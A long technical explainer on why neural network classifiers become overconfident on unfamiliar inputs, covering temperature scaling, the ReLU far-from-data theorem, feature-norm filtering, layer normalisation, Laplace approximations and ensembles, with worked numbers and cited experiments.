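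All these methods have limitations. Roschewitz and colleagues tested density-aware calibration among other methods, and concluded that methods designed for shifted data don't necessarily do much better than simple ones. The methods also rely on an assumption about inputs far from the training data. Familiar held-out examples can show whether slightly unusual inputs are misclassified more often, but not how quickly confidence should fall much farther away. For the patient with a glucose reading of 25, it shouldn't fall at all. The correction also does nothing when a dog's features land among those of trucks, because the density there is high.

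### Better decisions on familiar data

Recalibration gives a confidence score a meaning that people can act on when the data resemble the calibration set. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that if confidence is perfectly calibrated, accepting only answers with confidence above 80% keeps the error rate among accepted answers below 20%.

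Suppose an automatic decision has a loss of 0 if it is right and 10 if it is wrong, while asking a person always has a loss of 1. The decision should be automatic only if the classifier's chance of error is below 10%. In the running example with equal Gaussians, the correct weight norm is 2, but suppose training has produced a norm of 4. The classifier's confidence then reaches 90% at x₁ = 0.55, where its true chance of being right is only 75%. As a result, too many decisions are automatic, and the average loss is 0.87. Temperature scaling with T = 2 moves the cut-off to x₁ = 1.10 and lowers the average loss to 0.70.

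Squashing and recalibrating the score don't change how it ranks the inputs. Someone with enough labelled data could therefore find a better cut-off by trial and error, without recalibrating. But with calibrated probabilities, they can calculate the new cut-off directly whenever they change their minds about how bad each kind of error is.

Calibrated probabilities can only be as good as the labels used to fit them. When Dogah fitted temperatures to the full spread of human judgments, they were 1.26 to 3.48 times as high as those fitted to the majority label. Isotonic regression was also limited by its labels, so using a more flexible curve doesn't solve the problem.

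The savings also depend on the inputs continuing to resemble the training data. Suppose 5% of inputs come from another source, land at x₁ = 10 and have no correct label. The recalibrated classifier labels all of these without sending any to a person, and its average cost rises to 1.17. Sending every input to a person would cost 1.

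## Do deep networks behave the same way on unfamiliar inputs?

The last layer of a deep network is linear, but the layers that compute its features are not. As an input moves steadily away from the training data, its features may not move in a straight line. In one large family of networks they eventually do, and from there confidence rises as it does in a linear classifier. Ordinary photographs and scans are rarely that far from the training data, and networks are often less confident about unfamiliar ones than about familiar ones.

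### Why a ReLU network becomes linear far away

Hein and colleagues proved the result about distant inputs in 2018, for networks built from ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so for any given input it is either on or off. The proof also covers convolutional layers, residual connections, average and max pooling, and "leaky" ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of replacing them with 0.

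A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the idea:

s(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 2)

Below x = 0 both units are off and the score is 0. Between 0 and 2 only the first unit is on, and the score is 2x, as in the running example. Beyond 2 both are on, and the score is 6 − x. The network gives class R a probability of 0.881 at x = 1 and 0.982 at x = 2. The score then falls, crossing zero at x = 6. At x = 20 the network assigns the input to class L with a confidence within a millionth of 1, so the class a network favors far from its data can differ from the one it favors nearby.

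The proof for larger networks starts from the same idea. Once we fix which units are on, the network reduces to one affine function (a linear function plus a constant), Vx + a, where row k of the matrix V is the weight vector of class k. A network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N on-off patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many regions. Within a region, each unit's on-or-off condition confines the input to one side of a hyperplane. The region is the overlap of these half-spaces, so it is convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

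Now suppose we multiply an input x by an ever larger number α, so that αx moves outward along a ray from the origin. Each region is convex, so if it contains two points of the ray, it also contains every point between them. This means αx can never return to a region it has left. Since there are only finitely many regions, αx must eventually stay in one for good.

In that last region the network is a linear classifier. So as α grows, the score of the class with the largest v_k·x, where v_k is row k of V, rises steadily relative to the others, and the network's confidence in that class tends to 1.

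Two classes can tie for the largest v_k·x, but if no two rows of V are identical, this happens only in exceptional directions, like those parallel to a linear classifier's boundary. If the two leading classes have identical rows, they keep sharing the probability throughout the region. This happens in the small network for x below 0, where the confidence stays at 50%. The theorem therefore assumes that no region has two identical rows. Under that assumption, confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray. Hein and colleagues found it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition, unless its output is constant. Identical rows in all the outermost regions would prevent the overconfidence, but Hein and colleagues knew of no way to train a network to have them.

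Many newer networks replace ReLUs with smoother units such as the GELU, which is close to zero for very negative inputs and nearly a straight line for very positive ones. The theorem does not cover these units as it stands. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, tested small GELU networks that predict a number instead of a class. They trained one on the curve x² between −3 and 3, then tested it at −200 and 200, where the correct answer is 40,000. The network gave about 1,180 and 1,100, because its output grew in a straight line on both sides. The outputs of 14 out of 15 such networks grew without limit in both directions. In the other network, every unit switched off on the left, so the output levelled off there, much as in the two-unit example.

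When scores grow linearly at different rates, the softmax moves towards certainty, whatever kind of unit produced the scores. Units that level off in both directions, such as sigmoids, limit the scores. In the same experiment, a sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, though a classifier with scores that high could still be almost certain.

### How far is far enough?

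The theorem doesn't specify how far an input must be from the training data before the network becomes highly confident. To measure this, Hein and colleagues took images of uniform random noise and scaled up the pixel values until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. They tested four networks on 10,000 noise images each, and every image reached that confidence at some scale. They then clipped the scaled images back to the range of valid pixel values and measured the confidence again.

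| Network's training images | Median factor needed for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 9.9 | 99.8% |

For digits, "far away" is a very short distance, but the images of house numbers had to become much brighter than any screen could show. The last column is more troubling because clipping produces valid images, which the theorem doesn't cover. With a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the colour values to their maximum. The result looks odd, but a badly overexposed photo could look similar. Limiting pixel values therefore isn't enough to prevent overconfidence.

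These networks were small by today's standards, and multiplied noise is an unusual kind of input. A smoother kind of noise, without any magnification, gave much more varied results, with an average confidence of 0.463 for the digit network and 0.825 for the one trained on ten classes of photograph.

### Inputs that someone has chosen

Average confidence on noise is a poor guide to the worst case. Hein and colleagues also started from smoothed noise images and adjusted the pixels in 200 small steps, each of which raised the network's confidence. No pixel value could change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results still looked like noise, but all four networks classified them with an average confidence of 1.000. For the digit network, the AUROC for telling noise from real digits fell from 0.998 to 0.031, so the optimised noise nearly always received higher confidence than a real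 digit.

Before the theorem was proved, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, 2014) produced "fooling images" that people cannot recognise but that leading networks of the time classified with 99.99% confidence. One looked like television static, and the network labelled it a lion. They found these images by two methods. Gradient ascent calculates which change to each pixel will raise the confidence, while an evolutionary algorithm makes random changes and keeps those that raise it. The evolutionary algorithm needs only the network's outputs, so an attacker can use it without knowing the weights.

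Fooling images become dangerous when someone gains from passing a confidence threshold, for example by submitting a forged document to a system that approves anything above 99%. People are unlikely to send such images by accident. A threshold can work well on every unfamiliar image a developer collects and still give no protection against someone trying to pass it.

### Why unfamiliar images often get low confidence

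Softmax confidence still separates many unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Pearce and colleagues noted in 2021 that its AUROC on common image benchmarks ranged from 75% to 99%, and that methods designed to detect unfamiliar images typically added only 1 to 5 percentage points. If networks simply grew more confident on less familiar images, the AUROC should have been 50%, the same as guessing, or lower.

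Part of their explanation is that two-dimensional drawings show the wrong kind of unfamiliar input. The obvious way to make an outlier in a drawing is to magnify a training example, and a ReLU network then produces magnified features and higher confidence, as the theorem predicts. But multiplying a digit image's pixel values by 100 does not produce a valid image, and an unfamiliar input such as a picture of a shirt is not a magnified digit.

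The other part is that training turns a deep network into a filter. The network learns to extract the features that distinguish the training classes and to discard everything else. An input from elsewhere usually lacks those features, so its feature vector tends to be short. If it has some of them, they tend to occur in unusual combinations, so the vector points less squarely towards any class. Both matter because the score of class i, apart from its constant, is

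s_i = ‖w_i‖·‖z‖·cos θ_i

where z is the feature vector, ‖z‖ its length (the feature norm) and θ_i its angle to the weight vector w_i. Shortening z lowers confidence just as raising the temperature does.

A poor match in direction lowers confidence reliably only if the class weight vectors are well spread out. Pearce and colleagues found that training tends to give these vectors similar lengths and nearly even spacing. To test whether this matters, they fixed the last layer of a small digit network in several arrangements and trained the other layers. Every version classified about 99.5% of digits correctly, but only the evenly spaced version and the normally trained one were good at telling pictures of clothing from digits.

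With K evenly spaced weight vectors of length 1, they approximate the confidence as

confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1)·e^(−‖z‖(cos θ + 1/(K − 1))))

where θ is now the angle to the nearest class. Take ten classes and a familiar input with a feature norm of 10 and a cosine of 0.9. Its confidence is 0.9996. Halving the norm lowers it to 0.946, and reducing the cosine to 0.5 as well lowers it to 0.702. But an unfamiliar input with a cosine of 0.5 and a norm of 20 would get 0.99996. Filtering protects a network only as long as unfamiliar features stay short.

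Pearce and colleagues then searched for counterexamples among random images. They reduced images of digits to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, a format with 2^81 possible images, and trained a network on them. They then ran the network on 2^27 (about 134 million) random images in the same format. The images classified with the highest confidence were noisy, but all had strokes resembling the digits they were classified as. In further tests, deeper networks filtered more strongly.

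This result does not contradict the one from optimised noise. A random search can easily miss rare failures, because even 134 million pictures are less than one in 10^16 of those possible. The optimisation shows that such failures can still lie close to ordinary noise images. Linear classifiers showed a similar difference earlier between random directions and the direction along w, in which the score changes fastest.

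### Extrapolation or overlap?

When a network is overconfident about an unfamiliar image, there are two main possible causes. The image's features may lie beyond those of the training data, where the last layer extrapolates to high confidence, or they may fall among the training features, as with the dogs that a network mistook for trucks.

Pearce and colleagues estimated the share of each. They trained a network called ResNet-18 on each of five image collections in turn and used the other four as unfamiliar data. A confidence measure based on the softmax reached an average AUROC of 88.4%. They then replaced it with an estimate of how densely the training features lie around the new input's features, which can flag an input on any side of the training clusters. This raised the AUROC to 92.6%. They attributed the gain of 4.2 percentage points to extrapolation, because those failures disappeared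 once the detector looked at density. They attributed the remaining 7.4 points to overlap, since no detector that sees only the features can separate inputs whose features coincide. (The caption of their results table blames a third cause, rounding of the softmax to exactly 1, but the table itself gives that cause 0.0 points.)

Whether extrapolation or overlap caused the larger loss depended on the task. The network trained on clothing lost 9.7 points to extrapolation and 1.5 to overlap, while the one trained on photographs in 100 classes lost 2.0 to extrapolation and 17.5 to overlap.

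Both figures are rough. The 4.2 points include some failures caused by overlap between the training classes, where some familiar inputs rightly receive low confidence and unfamiliar ones are therefore harder to pick out. An imperfect density estimate would also cause some extrapolation failures to be attributed to overlap, because every unfamiliar input it missed would count as overlap.

Both losses almost vanished in a second experiment, which used a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. After further training on a new task, the network lost 0.2 points to extrapolation and 0.0 to overlap. But this experiment also used different data. Its five collections showed satellite views, cancer tissue, pets, flowers and bean plants, which are easier to tell apart than two collections of small everyday photographs. The improvement therefore can't all be attributed to pre-training.

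### Networks that fall back on a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) went further than the filtering argument. It proposed that as inputs become less familiar, a network's predictions approach the best prediction it could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, so ten equally common classes would get 10% each.

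They tested this on eight collections of images and text. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training set. The more easily the two could be distinguished, the closer the main network's predictions tended to be to the constant. The pattern also held for networks that predict a number and its uncertainty. Their predicted uncertainty rose on unfamiliar inputs, which wouldn't happen if all outputs just shrank towards zero.

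The mechanism resembles Pearce's filter. When Kang and colleagues rotated digits or added noise to photographs, less of each feature vector lay in the directions that the next layer's weights respond to. The signal faded from layer to layer until the network's constants dominated the output. When they set the features near the end of the network to zero, leaving only the constants, the predicted probabilities were close to each class's share of the training data. They saw the same trends in a larger network trained on ImageNet.

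They also reported exceptions. Digits altered to cause misclassification had larger features than ordinary digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant. This fits the behaviour of optimised noise, since an attacker's changes make the input match the weights better. Another exception, with no attacker involved, was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring a photograph moved the prediction towards the constant, but speckling it with random pixels moved it away and raised the estimated age. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network responded to rough texture as it would to wrinkles.

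Falling back on the class shares is cautious only if the classes are about equally common. If 95% of the patients in the training data for a screening programme are healthy, a network that falls back on those shares will call a completely unfamiliar scan healthy with 95% confidence. Kang and colleagues showed that the training objective can change what the network falls back on. They trained networks to predict the reward for each action, with 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for any fixed label is −3.5, so a network that ignores its input should decline. These networks declined more often as the images became less familiar, while ordinary classifiers almost never declined.

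### Do unfamiliar inputs have short features in newer networks?

Later work has partly confirmed the pattern. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on ten classes of photograph with only two features in its last hidden layer, so they could plot every image directly. Images of house numbers, which were not among the training classes, clustered around the origin. They also confirmed in larger networks that the length of the score vector is roughly proportional to the feature norm, so images with small feature norms tend to get scores close to zero for every class.

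In *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, Liu and Qin (2024) measured how far features lie from the decision boundaries. Familiar photographs tended to lie farther away than unfamiliar ones, which is why confidence works as a detector of unfamiliar images. But for both groups, the distance from the boundaries grew with distance from the average training feature. An unfamiliar image with unusually remote features could therefore lie as far from the boundaries as a familiar image with more central ones. In the same network, filtering keeps most unfamiliar features close to the boundaries, while extrapolation raises confidence on the rest.

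Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, examined 44 ImageNet classifiers and concluded that unfamiliar images do not have smaller feature norms in general. They trace earlier reports of smaller norms to simple networks and very long training. In one recent model, SwinV2, the typical norm also differed widely between familiar classes, so an image with a small norm could belong to a familiar class whose norms are usually small. Much of the evidence for the filtering argument comes from ResNets, and *One Model, Many Behaviors* warns that many detection methods may also suit ResNet activations better than those of other designs.

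Confidence remained a weak detector of unfamiliar photographs across the 44 models. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photographs also accepted 52.7% of unfamiliar ones on average. That figure ranged from 27.0% for EVA-02, a large pre-trained model, to 72.0% for a ResNet-50. Ten designs appear both with and without pre-training on a larger collection, ImageNet-21k, and pre-training lowered the rate in nine of them. For one version of SwinV2, it fell from 62.4% to 43.4%. The exception was the smallest version of DeiT3, which rose from 56.9% to 60.5%.

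Pre-training therefore usually helps, but much less than the near-perfect results from 2021 suggested. Some of the benefit may also arise because a larger pre-training dataset is more likely to contain the kinds of object that the test treats as unknown.

### What layer normalisation changes

Transformers and many recent image networks use layer normalisation, which rescales the activations of a layer separately for each input. It subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

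z̃_j = (z_j − μ) / σ

If a layer outputs 1, 3 and 5, the normalised values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Outputs of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 give the same normalised values. Before any learned rescaling, a normalised vector of n activations always has length √n.

Because the divisor σ depends on the input, the network is no longer affine on each region, so the ReLU theorem doesn't apply. Along a ray, the activations and σ eventually grow at the same rate, so their ratio approaches a limit. But batch normalisation, which ResNets use, subtracts and divides by fixed numbers after training, so a ReLU network that uses it is still piecewise affine and the theorem still applies.

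Layer normalisation thus limits the scores, provided that no connection carries unnormalised activations around it to the output. If it comes directly before the last layer, one class's score can exceed another's by at most √n·‖w_k − w_j‖ plus the difference between their constants. With n = 768 features, ‖w_k − w_j‖ = 1 and equal constants, the gap can reach 27.7. In a two-class model, the confidence then no longer tends to 1, but it can still level off within 10^-12 of 1, which is just as misleading.

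In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved a more general result for idealised networks with infinitely wide layers. If such a network trains to convergence on squared error, its average output over random starting weights is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs. Without layer normalisation, these similarities grow with the length of the input, and for some training sets the output grows without limit. Adding a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network makes the similarities level off, so the output stays bounded for any finite training set.

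The guarantee depends on which weights training produces. Ziomek and colleagues also proved that among weights that fit the training data equally well, some can give arbitrarily large outputs even with layer normalisation. This matters for classifiers because they usually train on log loss, and Soudry and colleagues showed that larger weights can keep lowering that loss when the data are separable. A classifier's scores would still be bounded whenever training stopped, but longer training could raise the bound.

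In experiments by Ziomek and colleagues, ordinary networks with two hidden layers continued whatever trend they had at the edge of the training data, while those with layer normalisation soon levelled off. The researchers also trained networks on small proteins to predict a measure of structural difference, then tested them on larger ones. Layer normalisation raised the share of variation explained on the larger proteins from 0.31 to 0.50, with little change on the small ones. They do not claim that levelling off is always right, since a trend sometimes continues. For a patient with a glucose reading of 25, a network that levelled off at a modest confidence would be too cautious.

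Layer normalisation directly before the last layer can also remove a useful sign that an image is unfamiliar, because it rescales every feature vector to the same length. A weak response to an unfamiliar image then looks as strong as a clear response to a familiar one, and only the vector's direction can lower the confidence. This may not matter much in practice, because when Kang and colleagues added layer normalisation to small networks, the signal from unfamiliar images still weakened in much the same way.

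### A claim about limits and a claim about typical inputs

In a ReLU network without layer normalisation, confidence tends to 1 as the input moves outward along almost every ray. This is a mathematical result, so no finding about photographs can refute it. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim of unlimited growth to networks that predict numbers, partly because a softmax cannot output more than 1. But a classifier's scores can still grow without limit, pushing the softmax probability of one class towards 1.

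This limit matters most where an input can keep growing. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to networks that predict a patient's condition from a brain scan and the time of the prediction. The scan's pixel values are bounded, but the time can increase indefinitely. The proof still works if only one input grows, as long as the classes' scores eventually change with it at different rates. The limit mattered in practice because predictions on synthetic and real data reached their limiting behaviour within a few years of the last observations. Amounts of money, counts of events and readings from a faulty sensor can also keep growing.

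The second claim, which is empirical, is that among images with ordinary pixel values, networks usually give unfamiliar ones lower confidence on average. Ziomek and colleagues suggest why both claims can be true. In their idealised ReLU networks with very many inputs, the similarities that determine the output hardly change until the input vector becomes very long, and the vectors for most unfamiliar images may not be that long.

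The second claim, unlike the theorem, depends on which unfamiliar images are used. Müller and Hein took a pre-trained ConvNeXt V2 network that classified 87.6% of familiar photographs correctly and tested it on five sets of unfamiliar ones. At the 95% setting, the network accepted as familiar 8.7% of a set of plant photographs and 60.1% of a set chosen to resemble the training classes.

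## Does averaging over uncertain weights cure the overconfidence?

Training normally produces one weight vector, and the classifier makes every prediction as if that vector were exactly right. Many other vectors fit the training data almost as well. They give similar scores to inputs near the data and increasingly different scores to inputs farther away, so averaging their predictions lowers confidence far from the data. This keeps confidence from approaching 1 there, but it can still level off much too high.

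### How plausible weights come to disagree

Suppose the weight vectors (2, 0.01) and (2, −0.01) both fit the running example's data. At the input (1, 1) their scores are 2.01 and 1.99, so they give almost the same probability. At (1, 1000) their scores are 12 and −8. Each classifier is nearly certain, but they choose opposite classes, so the average of their probabilities is about 50%.

Averaging helps much less when the weight vectors differ only in the size of the score they produce. For example, the weight vectors (1.5, 0) and (2.5, 0) give the input (10, 0) scores of 15 and 25. Both classifiers assign class R a probability close to 1, so the average is also close to 1.

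Bayesian methods replace these hand-picked vectors with a probability distribution. They start with a prior, which gives the plausibility of each weight vector before anyone sees the data. Bayes' rule multiplies that plausibility by the probability the vector assigns to the training labels, and the result is the posterior. The prediction is the average of σ(w·x + b) over the posterior. The sigmoid is applied before averaging because averaging the scores first would give a single linear classifier again.

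### The variance-adjusted sigmoid

This average has no exact formula, even for a linear classifier with Gaussian weights. The physicist David MacKay popularised a good approximation in 1992. If the score has mean m and variance v, then

P(R|x) ≈ σ( m / √(1 + (π/8)·v) )

The derivation replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative Gaussian curve, which, unlike the sigmoid, has an exact formula for its average over a Gaussian, and then converts the result back. The factor π/8 makes the two curves equally steep at zero. A mean score of 4 gives a probability of 0.982 if the score has no variance, and 0.858 if its variance is 10.

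The divisor works like a temperature that varies by input. Because it is always positive, it never changes the sign of the mean score, so a two-class model keeps all its predicted labels.

Unlike a recalibrator, the formula can also give different probabilities to inputs with the same mean score. In the running example, (1, 0) and (1, 1000) both have a mean score of 2. If the weights are independent and each has a variance of 0.25, the variance of the score is 0.25 times the squared length of the input. The probability of R is then 0.871 at (1, 0) and 0.502 at (1, 1000).

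### The Laplace approximation

To use the formula, we need the mean and variance of the weights. The Laplace approximation estimates them from a classifier that someone has already trained:

1. Take the trained weights as the mean. If training used weight decay, these are the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Stronger weight decay corresponds to a smaller prior variance, σ₀².
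2. Measure how sharply the total training loss curves upwards around those weights. With a single weight, a training example at x adds p(1 − p)x² to the curvature, where p is its predicted probability.
3. Add 1/σ₀² to the curvature and take the inverse. This is the variance of the weight. With many weights, the curvature and the variance are matrices.
4. For each new input, use the formula, or draw a set of weight vectors from the Gaussian and average their predictions.

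A large network has far too many weights for a full curvature matrix to be practical. The last-layer version therefore keeps the earlier layers fixed and treats the last layer as a linear classifier whose inputs are the network's features. With 2,048 features and one score, the matrix has 2,048 rows and columns, which is small enough to invert easily. With many classes, it grows to 2,048 rows per class, and further shortcuts become necessary.

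### Why confidence levels off below 1

Multiply an input by t, and leave out the constant b. The mean score becomes t·m, but its variance becomes t²·v, because variance is measured in squared units. The adjusted score is then

t·m / √(1 + (π/8)·t²·v)

As t grows, the 1 under the root becomes negligible, t cancels, and the adjusted score approaches m / √((π/8)·v). Confidence therefore approaches a constant below 1.

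In one dimension, with a mean weight of 2, the limit depends only on the variance of the weight:

| Variance of the weight | x = 1 | x = 3 | x = 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.777 | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.831 |

A confidence limit of 99.8% is still too high if the input belongs to neither class. A variance of 4 lowers the limit further, but it also cuts the confidence at the class centre to 77.7%.

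When the variance is small, MacKay's formula slightly understates how confident the averaged prediction is. Far from the data, each plausible weight gives a probability near 1 if it is positive and near 0 if it is negative, so the exact average tends to the share of plausible weights that are positive. That share is 84.1% for a variance of 4 and 99.997% for a variance of 0.25.

More training data push the limit back towards 1. With a very broad prior, a variance of 0.25 corresponds to about 38 training examples at the class centres. With 3,800 examples, the variance would be a hundred times smaller, and the classifier would again be nearly certain about remote inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg note that epistemic uncertainty vanishes in this framework as the data become infinite. But the framework accounts only for uncertainty about the weights and assumes that the score stays linear. In the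 clinic whose endangered patients all had low potassium, training on more patients of the same kind would only make the classifier more confident that high potassium is safe.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, extended the limit to two-class ReLU networks. Such a network eventually becomes linear along any ray from the origin, so the same cancellation occurs. With uncertainty in the last layer only, they proved that the limiting confidence is at most

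σ( ‖μ‖ / √((π/8)·λ_min) )

where μ is the mean weight vector and λ_min is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. If the data pin the weights down tightly in even one direction, this bound is close to 1 and guarantees very little. The proof uses MacKay's approximation and works for any Gaussian distribution over the weights, whether or not it came from Bayes' rule.

### Noise multiplied by 100

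Kristiadi and colleagues then tested the idea on inputs far outside the normal range. For each of four image collections, they trained a network on only the two classes that a network had found hardest to tell apart. They then gave each network 2,000 images of random noise with every pixel value multiplied by 100. With two classes, the ideal confidence on noise is 50%. The table shows average confidence in per cent.

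| Source of the two classes | Real images, plain network | Real images, last-layer Laplace | Noise, plain network | Noise, temperature scaling | Noise, last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.9 | 79.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 67.5 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 96.3 | 76.4 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 50.6 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.4 | 80.7 | 98.8 | 95.9 | 51.2 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 94.5 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 |

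On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating noise from real photographs was 11.3% for the plain network. Temperature scaling left it unchanged, as expected if rescaling preserves the order of two-class confidences. Last-layer Laplace raised it to 99.5%. On digits, the AUROC rose from 0.2% to 45.1% after temperature scaling, probably because of rounding. Temperature scaling made the network more confident about real digits, so many of those confidences would have rounded to exactly 1 and tied with those for noise.

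The comparison of average confidences gives the Laplace method some advantage, because Kristiadi and colleagues chose its prior variance partly to produce low confidence on noise that had not been scaled up, while they fitted the temperature only to familiar images.

The results were less consistent with all ten or hundred classes and noise multiplied by 2,000. Last-layer Laplace cut the average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for CIFAR-10 and from 99.5% to 5.9% for CIFAR-100. It failed for the ten digits, where confidence stayed at 99.9% and the AUROC was 9.6%. Kristiadi and colleagues concluded that all their Bayesian methods performed well on such noise, which is hard to reconcile with the digit result. That result doesn't contradict their theorem, which covers only two classes and guarantees only that confidence has a limit below 1.

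Treating every layer as uncertain helped with the digits, where one version brought confidence down to 55.6%. On CIFAR-10, the same version's confidence was 61.8%, much worse than when only the last layer was treated as uncertain. It also took 151 seconds to classify the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 1.7 seconds for last-layer Laplace and 1.2 seconds for the plain network.

Last-layer Laplace brought only small gains on ordinary unfamiliar images. Across eight pairings, such as a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, it improved the AUROC by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points. Most of these images aren't far out along a ray, so a correction that works mainly through distance has less effect on them.

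### Making the variance grow faster

Confidence falls all the way to chance level only if the variance grows faster than the square of the distance from the training data. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) achieves this by adding infinitely many ReLU features to a trained network.

Suppose a one-dimensional model has a ReLU feature at every point c along the line. Each feature switches on at its own c and then grows as x − c. Each also has its own random weight with mean zero, so the features don't change the mean score. At a distance x, all the features between 0 and x are on. Each adds variance in proportion to (x − c)², and summing these contributions from c = 0 to c = x gives a total proportional to x³/3.

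The mean score therefore grows in proportion to x, while the standard deviation grows as x^1.5. Their ratio shrinks as 1/√x, so confidence falls towards 50%. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that for any number of classes K, confidence falls to 1/K. The extra features don't need to be trained or stored, because a short formula gives their total variance. That variance is negligible near the origin, so the addition barely affects familiar inputs once the developer has centred and scaled the data.

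Confidence can fall slowly. If we add 0.01x³ to the variance in the one-dimensional example, where the weight variance is 0.25, confidence at the class centre drops only from 0.871 to 0.870. It is still 0.995 at x = 10 and 0.946 at x = 100, and it reaches 0.579 only at x = 10,000. A larger coefficient would make confidence fall faster, but would also lower it more near the data. To help with less remote inputs, Kristiadi and colleagues also added such features to the network's hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may lie farther from the training data than it does in pixel space.

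The extension lowered an all-layer Laplace network's average confidence on noise multiplied by 2,000 from 64.5% to 29.9% for CIFAR-10 and from 63.4% to 27.5% for house numbers. The ideal is 10%, but much of the remaining gap may come from averaging only ten sampled predictions. If each prediction put full confidence in one of the ten classes at random, the expected confidence in the top class after averaging would still be 27.5%.

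The designers chose the cubic growth rather than inferring it from the training data. It suits people who want to treat every input far from that data as unknown, but not cases like the glucose test.

### Do the members of an ensemble disagree?

As an input moves far from the training data, a two-class ReLU network's probability almost always approaches 0 or 1. The confidence of an ensemble that averages such networks therefore approaches the share of members that predict the winning class. If ten members split seven to three, it approaches 70%. If all ten agree, it approaches 100%, and the ensemble is no better than a single network.

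Retraining a linear classifier from a different random start doesn't create disagreement within an ensemble. Logistic regression with weight decay has a single best weight vector, and every run converges toward it. The ensemble's members differ only if they are trained on different examples, and with plenty of data even those differences become small.

Deep networks trained from different starting weights can end up with quite different final weights. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved that, under a mild condition on the weights, the uncertainty of an ensemble of ReLU networks settles at a fixed level as one input feature grows without limit. The same holds for several approximate Bayesian methods and for four common measures of uncertainty. They suggest that the level depends on how much the ensemble's members disagree. In a two-dimensional example, an ensemble trained to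 keep its members diverse had fewer large regions of constant uncertainty than an ordinary one.

In experiments by Kristiadi and colleagues with unscaled noise, the effect of using an ensemble varied with the training data. An ensemble trained on digits classified noise with an average confidence of 99.9%, close to the single network's 100.0%. Ensembling lowered confidence from 68.9% to 48.1% for networks trained on house numbers, but raised it from 64.7% to 73.9% for those trained on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 ensemble was still better than the single network at recognising photographs from CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 90.1% against 87.3%. Ensembles can work well on many realistic inputs, but their members do not necessarily disagree on strange ones.

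### The price on familiar data

In the two-class experiment, averaging had the drawback of lowering the digit network's confidence on real digits from 99.9% to 79.4%, although networks of this kind classify more than 99% of digits correctly.

Developers can control this trade-off through the prior variance, which they often adjust after training. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that, with the trained weights held fixed, raising the prior variance never increases confidence on any input, familiar or not. But it can lower confidence only so far. In the one-dimensional example with 38 training examples, even an infinitely broad prior leaves the weight variance at about 0.25 and confidence far from the training data at 99.8%. The prior matters most in directions where the training inputs hardly vary, because the data barely constrain the weights there.

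The prior variance is usually chosen to minimise log loss on held-out familiar data, which doesn't measure how the classifier behaves far from that data. Kristiadi and colleagues added a term that rewards uncertainty on noise images. This brings back some of the arbitrariness that Bayes' rule was supposed to remove, since someone has to decide which strange inputs to use and how heavily to weight them.

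Kristiadi and colleagues measured the same trade-off in the infinite-feature extension. When they tuned it on familiar photographs alone, average confidence on CIFAR-10 was 93.1%, close to the accuracy of 94.4%. When they also tuned it on synthetic noise, accuracy stayed at 94.3% but confidence fell to 85.9%. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar photographs, tuning on noise cut the share of clothing pictures accepted as familiar from 34.5% to 16.4%, but the share of house numbers only from 25.1% to 23.3%. The gap between confidence and accuracy was wider on CIFAR-100, where confidence was 62.8% and accuracy was 76.6%.

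Lowering a network's confidence can bring it closer to its accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the plain network was right 73.9% of the time, but its average confidence was 88.7%. Temperature scaling lowered the average confidence to 84.2%, and last-layer Laplace lowered it to 80.0%, both with the same accuracy as the plain network.

### Bayesian last layers for large models

Computation and memory matter even more for language models. Developers often adapt these models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that Laplace is difficult to apply even to these small matrices because using the full curvature matrix is infeasible, the usual compressed version still needs a lot of memory, and each prediction requires a backward pass through the model.

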